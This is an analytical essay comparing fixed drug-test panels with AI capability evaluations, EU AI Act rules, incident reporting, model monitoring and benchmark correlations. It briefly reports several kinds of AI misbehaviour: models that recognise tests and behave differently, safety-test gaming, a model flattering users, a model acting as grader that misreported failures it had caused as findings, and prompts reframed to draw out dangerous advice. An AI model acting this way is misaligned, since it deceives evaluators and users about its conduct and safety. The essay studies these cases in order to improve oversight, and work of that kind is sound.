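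Above all, the limit applies only to the kind of probe used. Testing the model on 300 chemistry problems puts no limit on how often it could find a weakness in a cipher. The same is true of an untargeted blood search, where 300 clear samples provide no evidence about drugs that the extraction method leaves behind.

The calculation does not apply to automated capability discovery, because the scientist model avoids repeating earlier tasks and picks ones it rates as interesting. Its 1,330 tasks are not a random sample, so a run that found no dangerous capability would not give a numerical estimate of the risk that one exists.

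### A list and a search in the EU code

The European Union's code of practice combines a fixed list with a search for other risks. Developers who sign it must assess the four specified risks. They must also list other risks their model might create, study the nature and sources of each, and decide which are systemic.

The European Commission's safety and security chapter gives developers some starting points. It names five broad types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Its examples range from major accidents to concentration of power and harm to animals. Developers must consider incidents and near misses, information about similar models, and relevant information from the EU's AI Office and its scientific panel. They can also use literature reviews, forecasts, and interviews with experts or members of the public.

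Developers must then test the model for every risk they have identified. They must include open-ended testing to find "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". This goes well beyond what most companies had promised in their own safety frameworks by 2025.

However, the code requires open-ended testing only for risks that a developer has already identified. Cyberattack is one of the four specified risks, so a developer must explore a model's cyber abilities freely and might discover that the model can find flaws in ciphers. The process for identifying other risks relies more on research and consultation than on experiments with the model. An unexpected test result can still lead a developer to add a risk to its list later, because developers must take relevant information about the model into account.

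The code is more flexible than OpenAI's framework about dangers that are hard to measure. For the four specified risks, developers must define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. For other risks, they may use different criteria if measurable levels are unsuitable. A developer can therefore judge a newly identified risk unacceptable before anyone has a good test for it.

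The experts who led the chapter's drafting wanted the AI Office to search for new dangers as well. They warned that nobody there was responsible for following developments in frontier AI and working out what they meant for the office, and asked for a foresight unit to do this. They also suggested reviewing the code about every two years, which would put the first review in 2027.

### Enforcement in 2026

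The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and ask for corrections, as Martino Lena explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026). It can also restrict access to a model and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026).

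Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions for developers of models that pose a systemic risk. By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of their recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

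The AI Office's power to run evaluations could matter for unlisted dangers, because the office could do open-ended testing of its own. Without such testing, it depends heavily on what developers report. Martino Lena argues that developers still decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that they don't have to disclose these as decisions. In November, three civil society groups, joined by researchers and members of the European Parliament, asked the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims, including their evaluation results.

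Developers have a lot of discretion even in how they test for listed dangers. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* describes biological evaluations as hard to compare because developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. Open-ended tests are even harder to compare, because a report that testers found nothing could follow a month of work by specialists or an afternoon of casual questions.

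A regulator could ask how many people searched, for how long and with what tools, and request the logs. The code already gives one benchmark: it describes at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations.

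## The case for keeping samples and monitoring use

Even a search without a list is limited to the methods and libraries that exist at the time. If some dangers will pass any test made in advance, laboratories and AI developers also need ways to find them later. They can keep samples and data to examine again, and they can monitor how people use a drug or a model. These steps can reveal dangers that were missing from a list, or listed ones that the first test failed to detect.

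### Searching old data for new drugs

A forensic laboratory in Copenhagen keeps the mass spectrometry data from blood tests on drivers suspected of taking drugs. Its instrument fragments everything in a sample, so the files may contain traces of drugs nobody was looking for. Pan, Rasmussen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Strategy for Efficient Retrospective Data Analyses for Designer Benzodiazepines*, searched 13,514 of these files, recorded between October 2014 and October 2020. They looked for 47 benzodiazepines, sedatives in the same family as diazepam, that were either designer drugs or medicines uncommon in Denmark.

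The researchers first decided how close a match had to be. They worked this out using 13 common benzodiazepines, because a second test had already shown which drivers had taken them. They set limits on a molecule's mass, the time it took to pass through the column and the strength of its signal. Together these limits removed 78% of the false matches and only 3% of the true ones. Searching all the files then took less than a minute.

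The re-analysis produced 99 findings. The laboratory had confirmed 47 of them while the cases were open, 43 had gone unreported, and the team judged the other nine to be false positives. If all 43 are correct, the original testing detected only 52% of the real findings. But no second test has confirmed the 43. Pan and colleagues cite an earlier re-analysis in which more than half of the tentative findings failed once researchers checked how long the drugs took to pass through the column. Pan's team tried to avoid this problem by searching only for drugs whose timing it had measured.

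Missing library entries explain only some of the 43 missed detections. Pan and colleagues report the signal strength for 41 of them, and 23 were below the laboratory's routine threshold. To find those 23, the laboratory would have needed a more sensitive search, not just a longer library.

The results also give a rough estimate of coverage, which ordinary test results cannot. Across Denmark, about 12% of the drivers' samples that laboratories investigated between 2015 and 2019 contained a common benzodiazepine. If the same share applied to these files, the 43 unreported findings would be less than 3% of all the benzodiazepine findings in them. This supports the defenders of lists, at least for benzodiazepines among Danish drivers.

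A similar search in British Columbia found a larger gap. For *Identification of Emerging Novel Psychoactive Substances by Retrospective Analysis* (2023), Skinnider, Mérette and colleagues searched data from 12,727 urine screens for 83 emerging drugs. Laboratories elsewhere had published the masses of these drugs and their fragments, so the team could look for matches before buying any reference standards. The search found 31 drugs that the province was not yet testing for, according to The Tyee's *New Tool Screening Designer Drugs Pee Samples* (2023).

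One was fluorofentanyl, a relative of fentanyl, which appeared in 301 samples and had been circulating for about half a year before researchers noticed it. The UBC Faculty of Medicine reports that it was absent before mid-2022 and rose sharply in the last few months of the study, which ended that August. If the laboratory received samples at a steady rate and all 301 came from the last three months, more than a quarter of the samples from those months contained it, so coverage can fall very quickly.

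The team used the matches to decide which reference standards to buy, favouring drugs that appeared reliably in more than ten samples or were especially dangerous. The standards confirmed some of the matches, and the laboratory used them to develop new clinical tests (Skinnider, 2024, *Hiding in plain sight*). Previously, an employee with time to spare needed about a day to look for one drug in 100 tests. The new method can look for 100 drugs in 10,000 tests, which would take 10,000 working days at the old rate.

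### Re-testing Olympic samples

Old data show only what the instrument recorded. THG broke down in the standard steroid test, so a laboratory could not find it in old data and had to test the urine itself with a new method. The International Olympic Committee (IOC) has stored samples from every Games since 2004 so laboratories can retest them as methods improve.

The IOC selected 1,053 samples from the 2008 Beijing Games for re-analysis, which led to 65 doping cases (IOC, 2017). Five came from a first round in 2009 and the other 60 from rounds that began in 2016, about eight years after the Games. For London 2012, laboratories re-analysed 2,727 samples and found 73 violations. The IOC withdrew 31 medals as a result, according to the International Testing Agency's *Re-analysis Program Olympic Games London 2012* (2022).

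These figures are a poor guide to how many athletes doped, because officials chose the samples they considered most suspicious. By November 2017 the main London programme had selected 584 samples and produced 44 cases, or 7.5%, but the final rate was 2.7%. Applying the early rate to all 5,000 tests from those Games would have given an estimate of about 375 violations.

Most of the London cases involved anabolic steroids and came from a test that did not exist in 2012. It detects breakdown products that stay in urine for a long time, so it can reveal steroid use after older tests no longer can. These steroids were already banned, and the main problem was that the earlier tests were not sensitive enough. The anonymous surveys could not show whether athletes whom testing missed had taken listed or unlisted drugs, but the re-tests show that many of those missed at the Olympics had taken listed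 ones.

Re-analysis of the 2016 Rio samples had produced ten positives by January 2026, according to ITA (2026), and the cases announced that month all involved anabolic steroids. ITA announced another in March. The Rio laboratory already had the newer steroid test during the Games (ITA, 2023), which may have left less to find later. The number also depends on which samples officials chose to re-analyze and how much athletes had changed their habits.

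The delays can be long. The Belarusian wrestler Soslan Daurov gave a sample on August 12, 2016, and a sports tribunal ruled on it on September 18, 2026, according to the ITA. Part of the delay is deliberate, because each new test uses up some of the stored urine and the IOC prefers to wait for better methods unless it has a particular reason to test sooner. The rules now allow ten years, up from eight.

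Waiting can improve the test, but it also lets athletes who doped keep competing. According to the IOC, though, re-tests before the Rio Games led to the suspension of 41 athletes who could otherwise have competed there. The International Testing Agency also argues that stored samples deter doping. That is plausible, but the number of athletes caught doesn't measure how many others were deterred.

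### The athlete biological passport

Stored results can also show that an athlete's body has changed, even when no test has identified a drug. The athlete biological passport, which WADA introduced in 2009, compares an athlete's new results with their earlier ones. The blood part tracks the oxygen-carrying protein haemoglobin and the share of young red blood cells. Transfusions and EPO, a hormone that stimulates red cell production, can change both. A part added later tracks natural steroids in urine, including the ratio of testosterone to a closely related compound.

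A simplified version of the calculation is:

**expected range ≈ athlete's average ± 2.6 × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n*)**

Here *s* is how much the value normally varies within one person, and *n* is the number of earlier tests. Suppose a male athlete's haemoglobin has averaged 14.5 grams per 100 millilitres over six tests, and *s* is 0.5. The next result should fall between about 13.1 and 15.9. A result of 16.4 would be normal for a man but very unusual for this athlete. The real software starts with limits based on other athletes and relies more on the athlete's own results as they accumulate.

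About 1% of results from clean athletes will fall outside such a range by chance, so an agency that tested 10,000 clean athletes once would flag about 100. Experts therefore look for other explanations, such as illness or training at altitude. If they agree that doping is the likely cause, the agency can bring a case without naming a drug. It can also use a suspicious result to decide whom to test next.

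In 2012 the Portuguese runner Hélder Ornelas became the first track and field athlete banned on evidence from the passport. The passport can also suggest how much doping other tests miss, as it did for endurance athletes at the 2011 World Championships. But an estimate for a group does not identify which athletes doped, and banning someone requires much stronger evidence.

The passport can also miss effective doping. In 2011 the Australian researcher Michael Ashenden and colleagues reported giving ten volunteers small, regular doses of EPO for up to 12 weeks. The total amount of haemoglobin in the volunteers' bodies rose by about 10%, but the passport software flagged none of them while they were taking the drug. Because the study included only ten people, the true detection rate could still be as high as 26%. The passport would also miss a drug that improved performance without changing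 any of the markers the passport tracks.

In 2009, in a case outside the passport programme, the International Skating Union banned the German speed skater Claudia Pechstein for two years because of unusual blood values, without a positive drug test. Blood specialists concluded only after the ban that an inherited condition could explain those values.

### Early warning networks

A laboratory that sees an unfamiliar drug once may not know whether it matters. Early warning networks pool such reports, so a laboratory can add a drug found abroad to its library before the drug reaches its own country. The search in British Columbia depended on published data of this kind.

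In 2025 EUDA, which runs the European network, added an alert system for serious drug risks and a system for assessing threats, which it first tried on potent synthetic opioids in the Baltic region. It also introduced a kit of reference standards for new substances. The kit could help laboratories confirm a drug sooner, which a warning alone does not let them do.

Hospitals can use the warnings and contribute to them. *Comparison of Laboratory Confirmed Drugs in Acute Recreational Drug Toxicity Presentations* describes research at a London hospital on blood left over from emergency patients. A laboratory compared the samples with a database that it updates at least weekly from European, British and American warning programmes. With weekly updates, a newly reported drug is added after three or four days on average, compared with about six weeks for a list updated quarterly.

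Drug checking services may detect a new drug before any hospital does, because people bring in samples before taking them. Substance, a service in Victoria, British Columbia, checked 794 samples in July 2025 and also confirms results for other sites. But users choose what to submit, so the samples may not be typical of the local market.

These networks depend on people sharing information. GAO found that reporting rules vary between American states and that police do not always tell hospitals and medical examiners about new drugs. A network also cannot issue a warning until at least one member has a method that detects the drug.

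### What AI developers find in their users' activity

When people use a model on a developer's servers, the developer can search its records of their conversations, much as a laboratory can search old data files. OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on accounts they have banned for misuse. These reports are the closest counterpart in AI to the findings from archived blood and urine.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese government had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. The company noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and spent about ten days investigating, banning accounts and warning victims. It estimated that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions.

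Cyberattack was already on Anthropic's list, and the company had expected such abilities to grow, but it was struck by how quickly they had done so at scale. A test before release can show that a model can exploit a flaw, but not how an organised group will combine the model with its own tools and staff. The episode therefore resembles the Olympic re-tests more than the discovery of an unlisted drug. Outsiders also had trouble checking the account, and some security researchers criticised Anthropic for not publishing the technical evidence they needed to do so.

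Monitoring can also reveal patterns that no single conversation would. In 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a system that summarises conversations and groups similar ones, so staff can study general patterns without reading individual chats. It uncovered a network of automated accounts producing spam to influence search engines. No single conversation broke the company's rules, so checking each one separately would have found nothing wrong.

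Reports of this kind include only misuse that a company has noticed and chosen to disclose. A rise in reported cases could mean more misuse or better monitoring, just as new reference standards may account for some of the rise in orphine reports.

### Incident reports and monitoring after release

The EU code makes some of this monitoring a formal duty for developers that sign it. They must track serious incidents involving their models and report them to the AI Office. The deadline depends on the harm, according to the European Commission:

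| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

A reasonable suspicion that the model was involved is enough to require a report. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The developer must also analyse the causes and report any related patterns from its monitoring, such as near misses. A similar California law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

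These deadlines start only when the developer discovers the incident or learns that its model was involved:

**total delay = time to notice + time to report**

If a developer takes six months to notice a breach, a five-day deadline has little effect on the total delay. Relevant information is often scattered, and it may be lost or overwritten in the meantime. The EU code gives this as a reason to track such information before anything goes wrong. Developers must keep incident records for at least five years. They must keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after a model's release, which is how long Olympic samples are kept.

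The code also requires developers, after release, to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and can normally delay publication of the findings by no more than 30 working days. This should make it easier for outsiders to find dangers that the developer had no reason or no wish to look for.

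### Testing older models again

A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are a better stored sample than urine because they do not decay and testers can copy and reuse them as often as they like. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. It did so partly out of concern for the models' possible interests, but keeping the weights also allows researchers to test old models with new methods.

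GPT-4 Turbo is the best example of what retesting can reveal. It exploited software flaws far more often once another team gave it better tools. The first test was a poor measure of the model's ability, much as the steroid tests of 2012 were a poor measure of doping.

Re-testing older models could also help when a danger is newly recognised. Claude made no serious attempt on AES until a researcher pressed it, so some older models might also have been better at cryptanalysis than they appeared in brief tests. Anthropic could give them the same encouragement and run CryptanalysisBench on them to find out when the ability appeared. That would indicate how long the gap in its published tests had lasted.

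Under the EU code, developers must update their report on a model when they have good reason to think their case for its safety no longer holds. Possible reasons include new tools, an incident involving a similar model, and a major improvement in evaluation methods. Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a model's capabilities, tendencies and tools have not changed. That exception is reasonable only if the developer also watches for better ways to test the model.

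### Privacy

People usually give blood or type a question for one purpose, and keeping the record lets others use it for another. A blood sample can reveal illnesses and medicines as well as illegal drugs. The Danish data are too sensitive to share, according to Pan and colleagues, so other researchers cannot easily check the 43 unreported findings.

Conversations with a chatbot may be even more revealing. In May 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright case brought by The New York Times. The company normally removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. OpenAI objected that the order violated its users' privacy, and the general requirement to keep chats ended that September.

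The main reason to keep old records is to search them for dangers that nobody recognised at the time. A developer could protect privacy by keeping only the conversations that its software flags as dangerous, but it could then lose the records needed for that search, because the software can flag only what somebody has taught it to recognise. With systems like Clio, a developer can delete the conversations and keep summaries of general patterns. This is only a partial compromise, because the summaries may leave out details that later matter, and users still have to trust the developer to handle their conversations properly until they are deleted.

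### Harm before discovery

The more serious objection is that monitoring works only after people have begun to use the drug or model. Suppose a new opioid kills ten people a month. If a laboratory notices it after six months, 60 people will have died. The Tyee reports that the British Columbia laboratory hoped to search its stored data every month. That might reveal the drug after six weeks, when about 15 people would have died. Monitoring would not have saved those 15, but it could help protect others who would have died later.

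This works because many people die separately, so the early deaths provide a warning. It would not work for a danger that did most of its damage at once, such as the catastrophes that OpenAI's framework addresses, because even a perfect incident report after the first one would come far too late.

Near misses and failed attempts can still give warning of a very large harm. If a developer notices someone trying and failing to use its model to make a weapon, it can ban the account and strengthen its safeguards before anyone succeeds. A developer can also monitor its own staff's use of a model before release, as OpenAI did with Astra.

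### Models that nobody can recall

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it, as OpenAI did within days when users noticed ChatGPT's flattery. If a model proves too dangerous after release, the EU code requires the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it as necessary. But if the developer has published the weights, anyone who has downloaded them can keep using the model on their own computer and retrain it to remove its refusals, and the developer cannot see what they do with it.

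Publishing the weights does make re-testing easier. Any researcher with enough computing power can run a new evaluation without asking permission, which could reveal a danger sooner than the developer's tests alone. The finding might help the developer with its next model and help potential victims defend themselves, but it would not remove the existing copies.

A developer can at first offer a model only through its own servers, an option the code lists among its examples of safeguards. It can then watch how people use the model before deciding whether to publish the weights. This trial period has limits, because people would be using a version with its safeguards in place. Since the developer could not withdraw the weights once they were published, its tests before publication would have to include versions that outsiders could make by retraining the model.

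## Whether the comparison holds for AI models

Nobody appears to have published a full comparison between drug panels and AI evaluations, or a rebuttal of one. A strong objection to the comparison is that drug tests miss new drugs largely because people make those drugs to get around laws and tests, whereas AI developers have no reason to give a model a dangerous capability just because nobody tests for it.

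An AI model's abilities are also connected in a way that drugs are not. A chemist can make an orphine without making a nitazene, but a company probably can't train a model to find flaws in ciphers without also making it good at mathematics. If so, developers' existing tests may detect dangers that nobody has named much more reliably than a nitazene test strip detects a new opioid. Developers can also spend weeks testing one model, while a toxicology laboratory has thousands of samples to test.

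If the critic is right about all of this, nitazenes and THG are a poor guide to AI, and developers who took them as a warning would waste effort looking for dangers that their existing tests would reveal anyway. The critic's argument about motive is the most convincing.

### Who adapts to the tests

Motive matters because a list goes out of date much faster when people are trying to avoid it. As a made-up example, suppose a panel covers 80% of the people who take dangerous drugs, and a tenth of them change drugs every year. If the people who switch ignore the panel, about 80% of them will move to a listed drug, and coverage will stay at 80%. If they all choose unlisted drugs, coverage will fall to 72% after one year and 47% after five.

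Athletes who took THG were trying to avoid the list of drugs that labs screened for. There is no sign that Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview its skill at cryptanalysis because the published tests didn't cover cryptanalysis. The skill seems to have come with general progress in mathematics and programming.

This is a real difference, but lists of AI capabilities to test can still lose coverage. Models gain new abilities as they improve, and evaluators are less likely to have listed an ability that no earlier model had. Drug panels would lose coverage in the same way if chemists kept inventing dangerous drugs for innocent reasons.

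Some people do adapt to AI tests. Someone who wants to misuse a model has good reason to choose a task that the developer has not tested or guarded against. Gal (2024), in *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations*, illustrates the problem with an imaginary AI that gives cooking instructions. When a user asks how to get French fries out of boiling oil, it recommends a utensil. If the user first mentions that the kitchen has no utensils, it may recommend using fingers. Testers can search for such prompts too, but a determined user can search for longer, so Gal, like Barnett and Thiergart, treats what testers find as a lower bound.

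That part of the example is about sensitivity, because the question about boiling oil was already on the testers' list. But Gal adds that there could always be another question, such as how to peel a potato, that becomes dangerous with the right prompt. If the testers hadn't included it, the list would have a gap in coverage.

People who misuse AI models still have less control over them than drug makers have over drugs. A chemist can make a new dangerous drug, but a user can mostly only draw out capabilities a model already has, unless its weights are public and the user can retrain it.

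Developers can also adapt to tests without meaning to hide anything. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, say that companies sometimes train models to do well on a particular benchmark, much as a school might teach its students to pass the SAT. On a test of dangerous skills, such training would make a model look more capable than it is, causing a false alarm rather than a miss.

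Developers have the opposite incentive in safety tests, where they want the model to look harmless. Gal describes a competition whose entrants see the safety questions in advance and make sure their systems answer them safely. Every system then scores zero risk, and only new questions reveal the remaining dangers. A developer that trained its model to refuse the requests in its own biology tests could get the same misleading result. Keeping some questions private, as Gal recommends, would expose the remaining risk.

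Some models can also recognise a test and behave differently during it.

### Benchmarks that rise together

A nitazene strip detects some unlisted drugs because their molecules resemble its target. An AI test might respond to unlisted dangerous capabilities for a different reason, since models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, measured how strong this tendency is. They collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. No model had taken every test, and only 23% of the possible scores existed. They hid half of a model's known scores and predicted them from the other half, together with the other models' results. Their method first stretches the scale, so that differences near 0% and 100% count for more, and then calculates:

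**predicted score = overall average + model's offset + benchmark's offset + correction**

The model's offset is how far its results are above or below average, and the benchmark's offset is the same measure for results on that benchmark. The correction depends on two numbers for each model and two for each benchmark, which the method estimates from the known scores. Half of the method's predictions were within about 4.6 percentage points of the real score.

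The method also worked on new models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tried it on 27 of them, using only five of each model's scores and data from before its release. The typical error was 4.83 points.

The predictions work because two factors account for most of the differences between models. The first is general capability, and scores on all 133 benchmarks rise with it. The second separates kinds of task, with coding and long documents towards one end and competition mathematics and web research towards the other. CyberGym, a hacking benchmark, is among the five closest to the mathematical end. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite research suggesting that the second factor may partly reflect how much a model was trained for each kind of task.

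They also report that two factors explain over 90% of the variation, but this figure is less impressive than the predictions. It comes from small blocks of the table with no missing scores. The widest block has 13 benchmarks but only six models, and two factors will almost always explain most of the differences between so few models.

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports a similar result for AI agents. Scores on 54 measures could be predicted from scores on the others to within about 0.063 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some benchmarks were harder to predict, which suggests that they measure something the rest do not.

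Benchmarks with different names don't always measure different abilities. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 that gave usable rankings. A model's rank on one reasoning benchmark predicted its rank on knowledge benchmarks about as well as it predicted its rank on other reasoning benchmarks. The team then tested whether a model's answers to individual questions were better predicted by one ability score for a pair of benchmarks or by a separate score for each. For knowledge and reasoning, separate scores hardly improved the predictions.

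All this supports the critic. If dangerous abilities rise with the rest, developers can use a general score as a warning of dangers that nobody has named. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* is one such score, and it combines many benchmarks into one scale. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on it in November. A jump far above the previous record would be a warning sign, as would a sudden rise in a model's time horizon.

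But these correlations probably make unnamed dangers look more predictable than they are. The models in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table range from about one billion parameters to 1.6 trillion, and the smallest are bad at nearly everything. Almost any two skills will correlate across such a wide range, just as height and vocabulary do among children aged five to fifteen. A developer needs to know whether its newest model has a dangerous skill that other leading models lack, which is harder to predict.

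The predictions were also helped by scores on closely related benchmarks, and no such scores would exist for a danger nobody has thought of. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid a model's score on one coding benchmark, its scores on other coding benchmarks often remained in the table.

Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice, tended to rank models similarly. In one analysis, a shared format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. Some of the agreement between benchmarks may therefore come from how the questions are asked and marked. If so, these benchmarks may predict results on another set of short questions better than they predict a dangerous ability that involves days of open-ended work.

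### Where abilities come apart

Among the leading models, the best one depends on the task. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, breaks the Epoch index down by field:

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 166 | 164 |
| Software engineering | 164 | 167 |

GPT-6 Astra also set a record of 170 in mathematics. These gaps are small. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best overall score had been rising by about 14 points a year. If the best software score rises at a similar rate, Fable 5.1's lead in software equaled about two and a half months of progress. A developer that relied on the overall score would not have badly misjudged either model.

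The index was a worse guide to real work. Epoch AI gave six models tasks that its own employees do and graded the results by hand. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly tied on the index, but Astra averaged 65% of the standard and Fable 82%. None of the six models fully met the standard on any task (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

In the previous round, in October, models did better on clearly defined tasks than on those requiring judgement. Hong and colleagues describe a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing, and then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Epoch's tasks cover only a few kinds of office work, none of it dangerous. Still, a 17-point gap between models with nearly the same index score is a reason to be cautious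 about using benchmarks to predict performance on long, open-ended work.

Capable models can also fail at things that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts. For one prompt, models had to look at a picture of coffee mugs and say how many in the foreground had no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and similar questions, their average fell to 85.8%. About 73% of all wrong answers involved visual perception.

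Kelly and colleagues chose prompts on which a failure would be surprising, so their results don't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general. They also found unexpected weaknesses, while a developer looking for unnamed dangers is worried about unexpected strengths. But their results suggest that tests for precursors could mislead a developer, who might see one of these models fail at an easy step and wrongly conclude that it can't do the harder ones.

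How much a model's unreliability limits an attacker depends on the attack. Someone who can recognise a correct answer may need only one success in several tries. But if a single mistake ruins a 20-step sequence, a model that works alone and gets each step right 97% of the time will complete it only about 54% of the time.

Capability tests are an especially poor guide to behaviour. Desai and colleagues found that safety benchmarks often agreed only weakly, even when they were meant to measure the same thing, such as bias or the refusal of harmful requests. Safe behaviour may depend on the task and the user, so they do not conclude that the tests are badly made. This fits the case of ChatGPT's flattery, which OpenAI's tests of mathematics and coding did not reveal.

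Some safety tests may really measure capability. One popular bias benchmark, BBQ, includes questions such as whether John or Maria is stronger, given only that they both go to the gym. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model may get this wrong, but so may one that reasons badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with their reasoning scores than with their scores on other bias tests. Desai and colleagues add that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies publish with a new commercial model. A company could therefore report progress on bias when only the model's reasoning had improved.

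*Safetywashing* (2024) combines several capability benchmarks into one general score for each model, then calculates how closely the models' ranks on that score match their ranks on a safety test. A low correlation means the safety test measures something other than general capability. The same calculation would work for a test of a dangerous skill, where a low correlation would be a reason to keep testing for that skill separately.

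Jin and colleagues come closest to doing this for dangerous capabilities. They tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological misuse and measured how much each model knew, how well it resisted persistent requests for harmful help, and how usable its answers were when it complied. The correlations between these measures ranged from 0.33 to 0.56, and even the highest leaves about two-thirds of the variation in the models' ranks unexplained.

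With 12 models, however, a measured correlation of 0.56 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to above 0.8. All three measures come from the same domain, and resistance to harmful requests is a behaviour rather than an ability. The results are a good argument against judging a model's danger by its knowledge alone, but they don't show whether skill in biology predicts skill at hacking.

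### An experiment that leaves one danger out

No published study seems to have predicted one dangerous capability from tests of the others. Researchers could find out by extending Zeng and Papailiopoulos's method from single benchmarks to whole domains:

1. Choose several dangerous domains, such as biology, hacking, manipulation and AI research, with several tests for each.
2. Run every test on the same models, with the same effort at elicitation.
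3. Hide all the scores from one domain, along with any general benchmark that closely resembles it.
4. Predict the hidden scores of the newest models from their results in the other domains.
5. Repeat this for each domain and report the errors.

The direction of an error matters:

**error = actual score − predicted score**

A negative error means the model is less capable than predicted, so the developer does some unnecessary testing, while a positive error means the model is more dangerous than predicted from the other tests. Researchers should therefore report the largest positive errors as well as the typical error. Suppose they predict the scores of 40 models to within five points, but predict a score of 30 for one more model that actually scores 70. The median error would still be under five points, but a developer that relied on the prediction could have released a very dangerous model.

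The researchers would also need to compare their prediction with a simpler one, such as one based only on a model's release date. If the simpler prediction were just as accurate, tests in the other dangerous domains would add no warning beyond the fact that newer models are generally more capable.

If the prediction method can use older models' scores in the hidden domain, it can learn how biology scores, for example, relate to hacking scores. That would be a fair test for a danger that developers have listed but not yet measured in their newest model. But no model has scores for a danger nobody has named. A stricter experiment would hide every model's scores in the domain and check whether anything else gave a warning, such as an unusual jump in general scores when the hidden ability improved. The easier test, which includes older models' scores, would probably make fixed lists look better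 than they are.

Some of the data already exist, because Epoch AI has scales for mathematics, software and hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used the hacking scale to compare GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at hacking, with the leading closed models. Researchers could try to predict the hacking scores from the other two scales. Cryptanalysis would be a better choice than hacking, because the published tests actually left it out.

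The main limitation would be the number of models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's 84 models come from only 13 companies, and 20 of the models are from OpenAI. Successive models from one company are not independent. If researchers tested 20 independent models and found no dangerous surprises, the true rate of such surprises could still be about one in seven.

### How quickly AI tests go out of date

A laboratory can use the same fentanyl test for years because fentanyl does not change. But an AI test that measures the right danger can still stop being useful once every new model gets nearly everything right.

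AI models can go from failing almost all of a test to passing most of it within months. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of it and frontier models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% on the standard setup. It scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, so the choice of setup made a difference of about 30 points. The first two versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework were 16 months apart, about twice as long as this rise in scores took.

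Harder replacement tests don't necessarily stay hard. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) presents Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions written because models were scoring above 90% on popular older tests. Gemini 3, which is no longer Google's newest model, scored 48.4% on the exam, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*.

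Unlike these two examples, hacking tests measure a dangerous capability, and they have had the same problem. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* reported in July 2026 that companies were replacing staged puzzles with longer attacks in more realistic settings. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said its AI agents had beaten every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. By late 2025 the company considered these benchmarks useless.

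Armadin sells AI security testing, so it has an interest in saying that free tests are inadequate. Its agents also had extra training and help from human experts, so their scores may reflect how well a specialist team can prepare for a benchmark more than what an ordinary user could do. But Axios also quotes Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which warns that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months".

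A drug panel that misses a new opioid gives a reassuring negative, whereas a test that has become too easy gives a clear positive, as when a model solves every hacking puzzle. The developer can respond with caution, as Anthropic did when it limited access to Mythos Preview. But the developer loses an easy way to show that a model is safe, and then has to build a harder test or assume that the model is dangerous.

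Lists of what to test for seem to last longer in AI than in drug testing. "Cyberattack" is still a sensible category even though several generations of hacking tests have become too easy for models. The American drug list lost 16 of its 73 entries in about 15 months, although a mass spectrometer can still detect all 16. Revising the list faster matters a lot for drugs, but an AI developer may gain more from building new tests within its existing categories. Those new tests would not help with a danger outside those categories.

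### A few models and very large stakes

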